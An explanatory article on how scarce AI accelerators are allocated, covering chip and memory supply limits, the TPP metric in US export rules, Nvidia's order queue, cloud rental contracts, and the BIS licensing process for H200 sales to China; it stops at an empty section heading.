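# How scarce AI computing power is allocated among customers: export licences, priority ratings and customer status

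## The scarce chips and the units used to count them

Allocating AI computing power means deciding which customers get the most advanced AI chips, or time on them, when there are too few for everyone who wants them. Chip makers and cloud companies make most of these decisions through ordinary sales. Governments make some too, and the United States matters most among them because its export law covers most of the world's supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes the export rules, requires licences for many foreign sales of AI chips, and its rules have at times included country quotas and lists of approved customers. Since November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) has required buyers in five countries to have a licence, but it exempts companies with American headquarters that meet reporting requirements.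 A Korean War-era law also lets the federal government move chosen orders to the front of a supplier's schedule.

The scarce chips are accelerators, which do thousands of calculations at once. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and running it consists mostly of multiplying and adding them. Most of these calculations do not depend on one another, so an accelerator finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor, which does a few at a time. The best-known accelerators are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia, a type of chip first used to draw images on screens. "Compute" is the usual word for the computing power that accelerators provide, whether the customer owns them or rents time on them. Developers use compute for training, which adjusts a model's numbers using large amounts of data, and for inference, which runs the finished model for its users.

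### Why supply cannot rise quickly

Supply is rising. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. But orders have grown even faster, and Nvidia's suppliers cannot add capacity fast enough to keep up.

An accelerator is assembled from parts made by several industries, and a shortage of any one part limits how many can be built. Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation before its current Rubin, puts two large processor dies (the cut pieces of silicon that carry the circuits) and eight stacks of memory into one package. A supplier with enough dies for 100,000 of these accelerators but enough memory for 60,000 can ship only 60,000 until more memory arrives.

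The dies come from very few factories, mainly those of the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes chips to other companies' designs. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported that TSMC's two most advanced manufacturing processes and its advanced packaging remained in short supply in the third quarter of 2026. New production lines need specialised tools, which now take up to eight months to arrive instead of three to six, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. By July, TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated.

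The next step is packaging. TSMC's process, Chip on Wafer on Substrate (CoWoS), places the processor dies and memory side by side on a thin slab of silicon, so that data can pass between them fast enough to keep the processors busy. Larger packages are harder to make and take longer to test. Tom's Hardware reported that Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as Nvidia's previous generation, and that Rubin could need up to seven times as long, so the same test machines turn out fewer chips. Industry estimates in the same article put TSMC's monthly packaging capacity at just over 106,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. The American manufacturer GlobalFoundries has agreed to make the silicon slabs for TSMC under a $2 billion contract, but doesn't expect to produce them in volume until the first half of 2028.

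Memory looks like the longer-lasting limit. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, which few companies can produce. The South Korean maker SK hynix (2026) expects demand to exceed supply through 2030 because the newest processes are technically difficult and new plants take time to build. SK hynix gains when customers expect a long shortage, so its forecast should be treated with some caution, but its contracts are firmer evidence. It has committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under long-term agreements. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) counted 14 major customers with such agreements, up from 10 a quarter earlier. On its earnings call, the company described its volumes through 2029, including those still under negotiation, as "effectively sold out". *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reported from the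 same call that customers were asking for more than twice what the company could supply. Its managers also warned that output will not rise in proportion to the number of factories, because high-performance memory takes up more production resources and finer circuits bring smaller gains than they used to.

A finished accelerator needs a building with electricity and cooling. Grid connections and power plants take years to arrange, so cloud companies reserve power long before the chips arrive. SK hynix's finance chief told investors that cloud providers' secured power capacity had more than doubled from a year earlier. An operator without power cannot use an early place in the chip queue, while others may have spare power but no chips to use it.

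### From the designer to the end customer

Nvidia designs its accelerators but has no factories to make the dies, so it orders them from TSMC, which also packages many of them with memory from SK hynix and others. Specialist firms such as Amkor and SPIL do some of the packaging. Server makers, such as Super Micro in California, build the finished accelerators into computers. A data-centre operator buys and installs the computers, then either uses them itself or rents out time on them. The end customer may be a software company that never handles the chips. Some large operators shorten this chain by designing their own accelerators. Amazon does so through its subsidiary Annapurna, which competes with Nvidia for capacity in the same TSMC factories.

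Someone chooses among customers at nearly every one of these handovers. The first choice comes well before a chip exists, when a memory maker decides who gets a long-term contract. TSMC then decides how much of its advanced capacity each designer receives. Chen reported, citing supply-chain sources, that Nvidia and Apple hold the largest shares and that Annapurna had recently gained capacity as Amazon brought more chip designs to production. Apple's share shows that accelerators compete for the newest processes with products unrelated to data centres.

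Nvidia then decides which server makers, cloud companies and other buyers to supply. In the October quarter it received $60.1 billion in revenue from the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The server maker then decides whose computers to build first, and the data-centre operator decides how much capacity to keep and whom to rent the rest to.

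A large buyer can improve its position by paying early. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $119 billion at the end of April 2026 to $390 billion by late October, and Tom's Hardware reported that multiyear memory purchases accounted for most of the latest increase. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) described packaging agreements with Amkor worth almost $3 billion and a plan for Kinsus, which makes the boards that packages sit on, to raise its capacity for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the present level. Such spending adds capacity to the industry, but it also reserves the output in advance, which leaves less for designers who come later without a contract, even if their chips are good.

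Governments regulate several of the same handovers. US rules make the exporter, or whoever re-exports the goods from a third country, responsible for obtaining an export licence (Mondaq, 2026). Under the November 2026 rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a fabricator or packager also needs a licence to hand over certain advanced chips if the designer lacks approved or authorised status with BIS. The same rule covers data centres outside the United States that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

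### Total processing performance

Regulators cannot simply count chips, because one new accelerator may do the work of many old ones. US rules therefore use total processing performance, or TPP. For any one chip,

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × the length in bits of the numbers on which the chip operates.

The legal text counts "multiply-accumulates", each of which is one multiplication and one addition, so its formula includes a factor of two. This gives the same result as counting the operations separately. The formula includes bit length because most accelerators run faster at lower precision. A chip can often process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so the product of speed and bit length stays roughly constant. Without the bit length, a maker could raise or lower a chip's score just by quoting its speed on shorter or longer numbers.

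Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824, or about 15,800. Nvidia's brochures also give a speed twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip zeros in the data, but the export rules use the lower one. The H200, a later version, has the same TPP because it does arithmetic at the same speed. It differs mainly in having more and faster memory.

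The TPP of a group of chips is the sum over all of them, the aggregate TPP. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million. To turn a legal threshold into a number of chips, divide the threshold by the TPP of one chip. Two thresholds show the scale:

| Threshold in US rules | In H100s or H200s | In chips with ten times the TPP of an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000,000 (compute that a foreign data centre provides to a Chinese-headquartered company, 2026) | about 760 | about 76 |
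| 26,900,000 (yearly shipments to one buyer under a former licence exception, 2025) | about 1,700 | about 170 |

The first threshold comes from the November 2026 rule, which applies to access for any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Rounding each chip's TPP up to 16,000 gives the same figure. The second threshold, from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), is equivalent to almost exactly 1,700 H100s. BIS abolished that exception in November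 2026.

A fixed limit on total computing power allows fewer chips as each generation becomes more powerful. A customer who could rent 760 accelerators without triggering the 12-million limit can rent only 76 when each is ten times as powerful, although the total computing power is the same. Whether the limit still makes sense depends on how much computing power a worrying use needs, not on the number of chips.

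TPP measures only peak arithmetic performance. It leaves out memory, which often limits an accelerator's speed in practice. The H100 and H200 therefore have the same TPP, although the H200 is better for many jobs. The memory shortage widens the gap between TPP and practical performance. Some large customers are moving from stacks of twelve memory layers to stacks of eight, which SK hynix's managers, according to 董, explained as a way to build more accelerators from a limited supply of memory. This can reduce a chip's memory without changing its TPP.

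The licensing system nonetheless uses TPP throughout. BIS classifies advanced AI chips under control number 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) simplified 3A090 and added matching entries for other products containing these chips. Licence applicants must state the total aggregated TPP of each item, according to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile. The newest rule refers to these chips as "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors". US rules have used "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" since Executive Order 14434, and the term implies nothing about what the chips or the models can do.

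### Permission, order and price

Who may buy chips, whom the seller supplies first, and what the customer pays are separate matters, and one can change without changing the others. People arguing about chip allocation often treat them as one.

Until November 2026, companies in Singapore could buy advanced AI chips for their data centres without a US licence, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explained. Nvidia said that it had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, in June 2025, while the authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. The US government put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only in November 2026, so for about seventeen months Nvidia was withholding chips by its own decision rather than because of a government ban.

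An export licence permits a sale but does not require one, so approved chips may never be delivered. The Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, Reuters reported from licensing data that a House committee had released. That figure is an upper limit on what could have shipped under those licences, and it does not measure how long the buyers waited.

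Prices can change without changing customers' places in the queue. SK hynix's long-term agreements set a volume, a price range and a deposit, so customers know roughly how much they will get and what they will pay. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC may charge extra to customers who want more than their original allocation, which could raise some costs by as much as 25%. Customers who pay the premium get more capacity, but most of the capacity has already gone to others on earlier terms.

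The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, one of two US statutes that affect chip allocation, governs who may buy chips by authorising the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to require export licences. BIS does so through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Congress stated in the Act that national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science and technology, and BIS officials cited this passage when they extended chip controls to the whole world in January 2025. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) observed that the November 2026 rule appears to stretch the Act from chip exports to chip rental services.

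Congress passed the Defense Production Act of 1950 in the first months of the Korean War so that civilian orders would not delay military production. The act lets the president require a company to accept certain orders and fill them ahead of others (rated orders), and direct how much of a scarce supply goes to which uses (allocation orders). The government can therefore use it to make an unwilling supplier sell, which it cannot do with an export licence.

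## How chip makers and cloud companies ration customers

Governments rarely order companies to supply accelerators to particular customers, so sellers mostly decide for themselves which permitted customers to serve first. Nvidia's decisions matter most because it sells more accelerators than any other company. Cloud companies that buy its chips make similar decisions when they rent them out, as do AI developers when they sell access to models running on those chips.

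### Nvidia's queue

In April 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the company's queue to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Nvidia first agrees a forecast with each customer, because chips and data centres both take a long time to build. Customers get a place in the queue only by sending a purchase order, and Nvidia fills these in the sequence they arrive. If a customer's data centre isn't ready, Nvidia may supply another customer first to keep its own production moving.

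Suppose one company orders 10,000 accelerators in January, another orders 10,000 in March, and Nvidia has 10,000 to ship in September. The January customer is first in line, but if its grid connection slips to December, the September batch goes to the March customer, whose building is finished. Huang told investors on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 26 August, that customers often have to secure land, power and a building shell two to three years in advance.

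Payment terms depend on who is buying. By the summer of 2026, Nvidia was taking longer to collect payment, 60 days on average, because it had given certain customers with strong credit ratings extra time to pay for large purchases. But Reuters reported in January 2026 that Nvidia wanted full payment in advance from Chinese buyers of the H200, which left them with the risk that a government might block the delivery.

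Many customers order from a server maker, which has its own queue, rather than from Nvidia. Nvidia's first-come rule therefore covers only the first sale, even if the company follows it exactly. Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, blamed this "very complicated" chain of sales for chip smuggling when he testified to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, according to *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* in The Straits Times.

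Outsiders can't check whether Nvidia follows it, because the company does not publish its order book. Fortune (2024) reported that Larry Ellison, the cofounder of the software and cloud company Oracle, described a dinner at which he and Elon Musk "begged" Huang for more GPUs. Huang told Patel that the dinner took place but denied that they begged, and said they simply had to place an order. Neither account shows whether the dinner changed anyone's delivery date.

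Nvidia has a practical reason to persuade customers that the queue is fair. Huang was already assuring them of this in February 2024, and Fortune (2024) explained that customers who suspect favouritism may order more than they need or turn to other suppliers. Over-ordering spreads easily. A company that needs 1,000 chips and expects to receive half of what it asks for orders 2,000. When its competitors do the same, orders double while real need stays the same, and Nvidia can no longer tell how much to build.

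### Securing supply before rivals do

Nvidia can promise deliveries because it has reserved what it needs from its own suppliers in advance. At a conference in March 2026, Huang said he had already secured memory, wafers, packaging, connectors and cables. He also welcomed general scarcity, according to PC Gamer's *I think the fact that everything is scarce is fantastic for us*, arguing that customers with limited land and power won't risk them on an unproven chip, and that Nvidia could deliver when others couldn't. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had committed $390 billion to suppliers by late October, with $69 billion due by the end of January 2027 and another $203 billion in the following fiscal year.

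Buying on this scale leaves less for competitors, and it may also get Nvidia a better price. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* cited estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that in 2027 SK hynix could charge Nvidia $3.00 to $3.30 per gigabit for HBM4, the newest high-bandwidth memory, and charge AMD, Amazon, Broadcom and Google $3.70 to $4.10. At the midpoints of those ranges, the memory for an accelerator with 288 gigabytes (2,304 gigabits) would cost Nvidia about $1,700 less. The companies keep the actual prices private, but a discount for the largest buyer would be normal in any industry.

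### Customers that Nvidia part-owns or supports

Some of the companies waiting for chips have received money from Nvidia. On its August call, Nvidia said its investments in frontier AI labs, which develop the most advanced models, totalled nearly $50 billion. Tom's Hardware also listed $108.5 billion in Nvidia guarantees, including up to $105 billion for an Ohio data-centre campus that an OpenAI affiliate will use. Nvidia expects the labs it backs to bring in roughly a quarter of its business next year.

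Nvidia also supports some neoclouds. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are companies that mainly rent out accelerators. Lenders usually want one customer to commit to renting a whole data centre for years before they will finance it. Under an arrangement Nvidia described in August, it promises to pay for part of the capacity whether or not anyone uses it, and it receives a share of the rental revenue above the guaranteed amount. The neocloud can then keep the remaining capacity for smaller customers and shorter contracts.

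Nvidia denies that its investments in customers buy them a better place in the queue. When it announced its plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, a spokesperson said in a statement carried by 3DTested that the investments would not affect supply to other customers, and that Nvidia would treat each as a top priority "with or without any equity stake". Huang told Patel that Nvidia avoids picking winners and that when it invests in one lab it invests in all of them. He also said in that interview that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's help.

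These statements are compatible, because Nvidia could fill every purchase order in turn and still influence who gets chips. Its investments and guarantees help determine who can afford to place an order and who has a building ready. According to Tom's Hardware, Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief at the time, questioned the criteria for choosing which companies received such support. SemiAnalysis also believes that Nvidia informally gives preferential access to SK Group, the parent of its main memory supplier, though nobody has confirmed this.

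Other sellers of compute also invest in their customers. Huang said that Google and Amazon put large sums into Anthropic early on and that Anthropic used their compute in return. He regretted that Nvidia had not been in a position to do the same.

### Complaints to competition authorities

Nvidia told investors in its 2025 list of business risks that antitrust authorities in China, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union had asked about its "efforts to allocate supply". They also asked about its investments in companies that develop AI models, and the French competition authority collected information for an inquiry into graphics cards and cloud services. The questions about both supply and investments suggest that regulators see a possible link between the two, though a request for information is not an accusation.

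Jonathan Ross, then head of the rival chip company Groq, told The Wall Street Journal in February 2024 that customers feared Nvidia would delay their orders if it learned they were talking to a competitor. This claim is very hard to test because each customer sees only its own order, and a delivery delayed in retaliation looks the same as one delayed by a memory shortage. Groq has since become an Nvidia partner.

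In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions attached to its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. Those conditions included supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. The regulator didn't explain which of Nvidia's actions broke them, and US export rules already prohibited some of the sales that Chinese customers wanted.

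### Reserved, on-demand and spot capacity

A cloud company has a fixed number of accelerators on any given day and sells time on them under several kinds of contract. The contracts differ in price, but in a shortage it matters more how firmly each one guarantees access.

| Way of renting | What the customer commits | What happens in a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term reservation | Payment for a year or more, usually whether or not it uses the chips | It keeps its chips until the contract ends |
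| Fixed-term block | Payment in advance for particular dates | It keeps its chips for those dates, but latecomers may find no dates on sale |
| On-demand | Nothing beyond the time it uses | It usually keeps chips that are already running, but the provider may refuse new requests |
| Spot | Nothing beyond the time it uses, at a discount | The provider takes the chips back at short notice |

Spot customers lose their chips first. A provider sells spot time on capacity that would otherwise sit idle, including machines that another customer has reserved but isn't using, and takes it back when someone with a stronger claim needs it. Amazon gives two minutes' warning and Google gives 30 seconds. Interruptions are tolerable for work that divides into small independent pieces, but much worse for training a large model, where thousands of chips work on one calculation and losing a few can stop them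 all. The customer has to save its progress often and, after an interruption, repeat the work done since the last save.

On-demand customers are next. The provider seldom switches off a machine they are already running, but anyone who stops a machine overnight to save money may not get it back in the morning. In a long shortage, experienced customers keep running machines they don't need, which makes the shortage worse for everyone else.

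Fixed-term blocks serve customers who need many chips for a short job. Amazon introduced its version, Capacity Blocks, in 2023. The customer picks dates in advance and pays the full price up front. Some discount plans offer a lower rate to customers who promise to spend a certain amount for one or three years. Unlike a reservation, these plans don't guarantee that a chip will be available when the customer asks for one.

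The largest cloud companies also compete with their own customers for rented capacity. Nvidia said some of the growth in its neocloud business came from these companies renting capacity from neoclouds to supplement their own data centres. A small firm that turns to a neocloud because Microsoft or Amazon has nothing available may find that one of them has already rented the neocloud's capacity.

### Usage limits and paid priority for AI models

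AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, and they run short of compute too. Nvidia told investors in August that compute, rather than customer demand or technology, was limiting the labs' growth. The labs ration compute among their customers in two main ways.

Business customers, whose software sends requests to a model, have rate limits, which cap the amount of text they can process per minute. OpenAI has raised these limits automatically as a customer's total spending grows. Since 2025 it has also let customers pay more for priority processing or less for "flex" processing, which is slower and sometimes unavailable. Work that can wait up to a day costs about half the normal price. Anthropic has sold priority to customers who commit to a certain volume for a set number of months, which resembles a cloud reservation.

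Individual subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so the developer can't ration them through hourly price changes and limits their usage instead. In August 2025 Anthropic added weekly limits to its existing five-hour limits, and said they would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. In March 2026 it made subscribers use up their five-hour allowance faster at busy times on weekdays. It singled out busy hours because compute can't be stored. A request that moves from noon to midnight costs the company almost nothing, because the chips would otherwise have stood idle.

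### Waiting times and rental prices in 2026

In August 2026 Nvidia forecast that its revenue would grow by about 70% in fiscal 2028, which begins in late January 2027, although customers' forecasts implied that it would double. For every $100 of revenue in fiscal 2027, customers want to buy $200 in fiscal 2028 and Nvidia can deliver $170, which leaves 15% of demand unfilled. The true gap may be smaller, because customers risk little by overstating their forecasts and Nvidia raised its own in November. Nvidia still expected the shortage to last at least until fiscal 2028 ends in January 2028.

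The shortage means delays for new customers. In November 2026, eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays*, citing the Taiwanese newspaper China Times, reported waits of 26 to 40 weeks for new orders of the B300, an improved Blackwell accelerator. The GB300, which combines the accelerator with an ordinary processor, took 14 to 26 weeks. Orders already under way were arriving normally.

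Cloud capacity was equally tight. Nvidia told investors in August that its chips were "fully utilized" in every cloud it supplied, but a chip can be impossible to rent and still be on sale. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says its H100/H200 GPUs are not sold out* (2025) covered an earlier confusion between the two, when Nvidia explained that cloud companies could rent out every H100 and H200 they had while Nvidia could still fill new orders for both.

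Rental prices rose sharply during 2026. The H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up from $2.69 one month earlier, according to figures from the compute-trading platform Ornn reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). At those rates, the price of running 1,000 H100s for a month rose from about $1.96 million to $2.39 million. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported an analysis of Ornn's data by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found that rents since January had risen 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 (a Blackwell chip) and 35% for the H100. Even the A100, a six-year-old chip, cost more to rent than at the start of the year, although accelerators normally lose value as better ones appear.

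Price levels are harder to measure than price changes. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that advertised H100 prices in mid-October were about 29% higher than transaction prices. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) uses a third measure, an "implied" price.

| Date in 2026 | Chip | Price per chip per hour | Kind of measure |
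|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | H100 | $3.28 | Ornn rental price |
| 7 September | H200 | $4.56 | Ornn rental price |
| 7 September | B200 | $6.75 | Ornn rental price |
| Mid-October | H100 | $2.74 | Index of neocloud transactions |
| 12–18 October | H100 | $3.53 | Median of 36 advertised prices |
| 28 November | B200 | $9.52 | Implied price |
| 28 November | B300 | $10.85 | Implied price |

The two B200 rows look like a 41% rise in under three months, but the methods differ, so they can't support that conclusion.

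Offering more money didn't always secure servers. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* described a Chinese customer who sought a three-month rental in early September and found nothing at 100,000 yuan a month per H100 server, though a batch of similar servers had just gone for 85,000. Another customer accepted ten H200 servers in place of sixteen H100 servers because delivery mattered more than the model. Export controls make China's market unusually thin, so these cases may overstate the shortage elsewhere.

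Chinese companies faced an even longer queue for the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation chip that needs no export licence. Stockton's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* relayed a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Nvidia would deliver only about 1% of their $70 billion in orders over the next few months. At the reported price of $11,000 each, those orders amount to about 6.4 million chips. That is about nine times the 700,000 that Nvidia expected to deliver by the end of 2027, more than a year later, so the orders probably include some of the over-ordering that a queue encourages.

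### Why Nvidia doesn't simply charge more

When customers want more than a seller has, the seller could raise its price until demand equals supply, at what economists call the market-clearing price. Rental prices moved towards that level in 2026, but Nvidia has kept its chip prices below it and made customers wait. When Patel asked whether the highest bidder gets the chips, Huang said Nvidia never allocates them that way. He called it bad business practice and said he wanted customers to be able to depend on a quoted price even "if demand goes through the roof".

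Nvidia has reason not to raise prices sharply when chips are scarce. Customers commit money to land and power years before their chips arrive. If Nvidia could double the price when a building was nearly finished, the customer would have little choice but to pay, and would hesitate to build around Nvidia's chips again. Several of the largest customers already have alternatives. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, and an analyst on the August call pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were designing theirs too. Patel suggested to Huang that, because Nvidia earns margins of about 70%, customers could justify using a rival chip that was up to 70% worse. Huang replied that companies designing chips for others earn margins nearly as high, so the saving is small.

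An auction would also concentrate sales. Five customers already account for about 60% of Nvidia's business, and they could outbid others for more. Nvidia benefits from having many customers, because programmers write software for chips they expect to find everywhere, and that software gives customers a reason to stay with Nvidia. Patel suggested that Nvidia deliberately spreads scarce chips among neoclouds for this reason. Huang rejected that description, although his account of helping neoclouds get started gives it some support.

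Nvidia's prices are high even though they are below what the market would bear. The company keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct cost of its products. It expects that to fall to 72 or 73 cents in fiscal 2028 because memory is becoming so expensive, even after price rises that take effect in the first quarter of that year. A company charging as much as the shortage allowed would probably not let its margin fall. Nvidia does recover some of the money it forgoes on prices, notably by taking a share of neoclouds' rental revenue, an arrangement under which Kress told investors that Nvidia gets paid twice.

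### Who gets served

Large companies that can plan years ahead and borrow cheaply do best under these arrangements. Amazon's cloud business, for example, has arranged to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs by the middle of 2028. In August, analysts at SiliconANGLE advised other businesses to seek multiyear commitments and contracts that name exact quantities, with an agreed substitute such as Blackwell if Rubin is unavailable. They considered a firm contract far more valuable than a small discount. But a company can follow that advice only if it knows what it will need in three years and can convince a lender of it.

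A start-up with money for six months, or a university laboratory with a one-year grant, usually can't sign a long-term contract. It rents on demand or takes spot capacity, so it is the first to lose access and pays the rents that have risen fastest. Households also lose out. eTeknix reported that memory makers are favouring servers, which could delay Nvidia's next generation of consumer graphics cards beyond its planned start of production in late 2027.

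Nvidia told investors that the frontier labs were growing faster than their balance sheets and credit could support. It helped finance their expansion because it expects them to become some of the largest technology companies in history. A hospital or university that needs a few hundred accelerators can't offer a comparable return.

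## Export licences: from application to shipment

Nvidia may need the US government's permission before it can deliver chips to a company in its queue. The seller classifies the chip, checks where it is going and who owns the buyer, and applies to BIS if the sale needs a licence. BIS consults other departments, then approves the application, usually with conditions, refuses it, or leaves it undecided. Nvidia's attempt to sell its H200 accelerator to Chinese internet companies went through this procedure, and in November 2026 a House committee published records of the results.

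### Which sales need a licence

The seller first finds the control number that fits its product, 3A090 for a chip or 4A090 for a computer. Paragraph "a" of 3A090 covers the most powerful chips, including data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times that threshold. A computer that also counts as an encryption product has a different number, ending in ".z", but the same controls apply.

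TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but US law applies to the chip even if it never enters the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the rule's worldwide reach for AI chips when it rewrote other parts of its regulations in November 2026.

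The seller then checks the destination. For years, sellers have needed licences to ship these chips to China, Russia and other countries that Washington treats as security risks. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it considered the risk of diversion there (chips being passed on to someone not allowed to have them) higher than normal. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries.

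Since November 2023, a seller has needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, wherever the chips will be. Otherwise a Chinese company could buy them through a European subsidiary. BIS later shelved the worldwide licensing rule of January 2025, which had absorbed this requirement, but confirmed that it was still enforcing the older version, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. The seller has to trace ownership up to the ultimate parent. If a French data-centre company belongs to a Dutch holding company, and the holding company belongs to a group in Shenzhen, the ultimate parent is in China.

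Under the rules in force since November 2026, an order for H200s comes out as follows:

| Buyer | Where the chips will be | Does the seller need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| French-owned company | France | No |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | France | Yes |
| Singaporean-owned company | Singapore | Yes |
| Subsidiary of an American company | Singapore | No, if the seller meets reporting requirements |
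| Chinese company | China | Yes |

The answers marked "No" can change if the data centre rents large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, because that use needs a licence in any country.

### How BIS reviews an application

BIS announces in advance how it will review each kind of application. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant persuades it to make an exception. According to the law firm Fenwick, refusal was almost certain before January 2026, when this standard applied to every AI chip of the H200's class bound for China. Under case-by-case review, BIS judges each application on its facts. The seller's chances are better, but BIS can still refuse a licence even if the seller meets all the published conditions.

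Both standards let officials grant or withhold access to a scarce product. Under a presumption of denial, they grant it only as an exception, so a buyer needs an unusually strong case or powerful supporters. Under case-by-case review, they also choose among buyers who all qualify. Nvidia says it fills purchase orders in the sequence they arrive, but BIS has no such rule for chips. It can approve a later application first, license fewer chips than the seller asked for, or approve one company and refuse its competitor.

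The review standard also affects how many sellers apply. When the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 to case-by-case review, the agency predicted about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a real chance of approval. A small number of refusals under a presumption of denial may therefore mean only that few sellers applied.

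That rule took effect on 15 January 2026. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between processor and memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, so BIS seems to have set the limits to include it. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip with a TPP of about 36,000, is still subject to the presumption of denial.

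Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A distributor that has H200s in Singapore and wants to send them to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia faces the same presumption, although it could get case-by-case review for a data centre in China.

The seller must send BIS certifications and supporting evidence. It must show that the sale won't take chips from American customers, whom several of the conditions put first. It must also confirm that no military or weapons programme will use the chips, describe the site's physical security, and explain how the buyer will screen its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the seller must list the intended remote users from China and seven other countries. The buyer needs BIS's agreement to share the weights (the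 numbers that make up a model) of any model trained on the chips with users the application did not disclose. BIS returns to its presumption of denial if the application contains neither these certifications nor a promise to supply them before export.

An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the seller claimed. The laboratory can't have a financial stake in anyone involved in the sale. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, and exporters who use it then lose case-by-case review until they find another.

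BIS estimates that its general application form takes 29.7 minutes to complete. Collecting the evidence takes far more work, and ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns of the cost of gathering the information needed even to apply. Much of that information has to come from the Chinese buyer, so the seller may be unable to apply if the buyer won't disclose its customers.

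The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may also review licence applications under a 1995 executive order, and they have 30 days to send BIS their recommendations. If the departments disagree, the case goes to more senior officials and can reach the president. The order allows 90 days for the whole process, not counting time BIS spends waiting for the applicant to supply information.

An approval names the parties, the goods and the quantity, and the seller must keep to the conditions attached to it. If BIS intends to refuse, it tells the applicant why, and the applicant may reply and later appeal. A pending application is harder to contest because there is no decision to appeal, and the seller still cannot ship. Such delays have become more likely. Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff* reported that slow processing was holding up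 permits for Nvidia's sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and China.

Sellers and buyers also have to plan for policy changes. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS change its rules without prior public comment, as it did for the H200. BIS could restore the presumption of denial for that chip just as quickly, while a buyer is still building a data centre for it.

### The H200 licences

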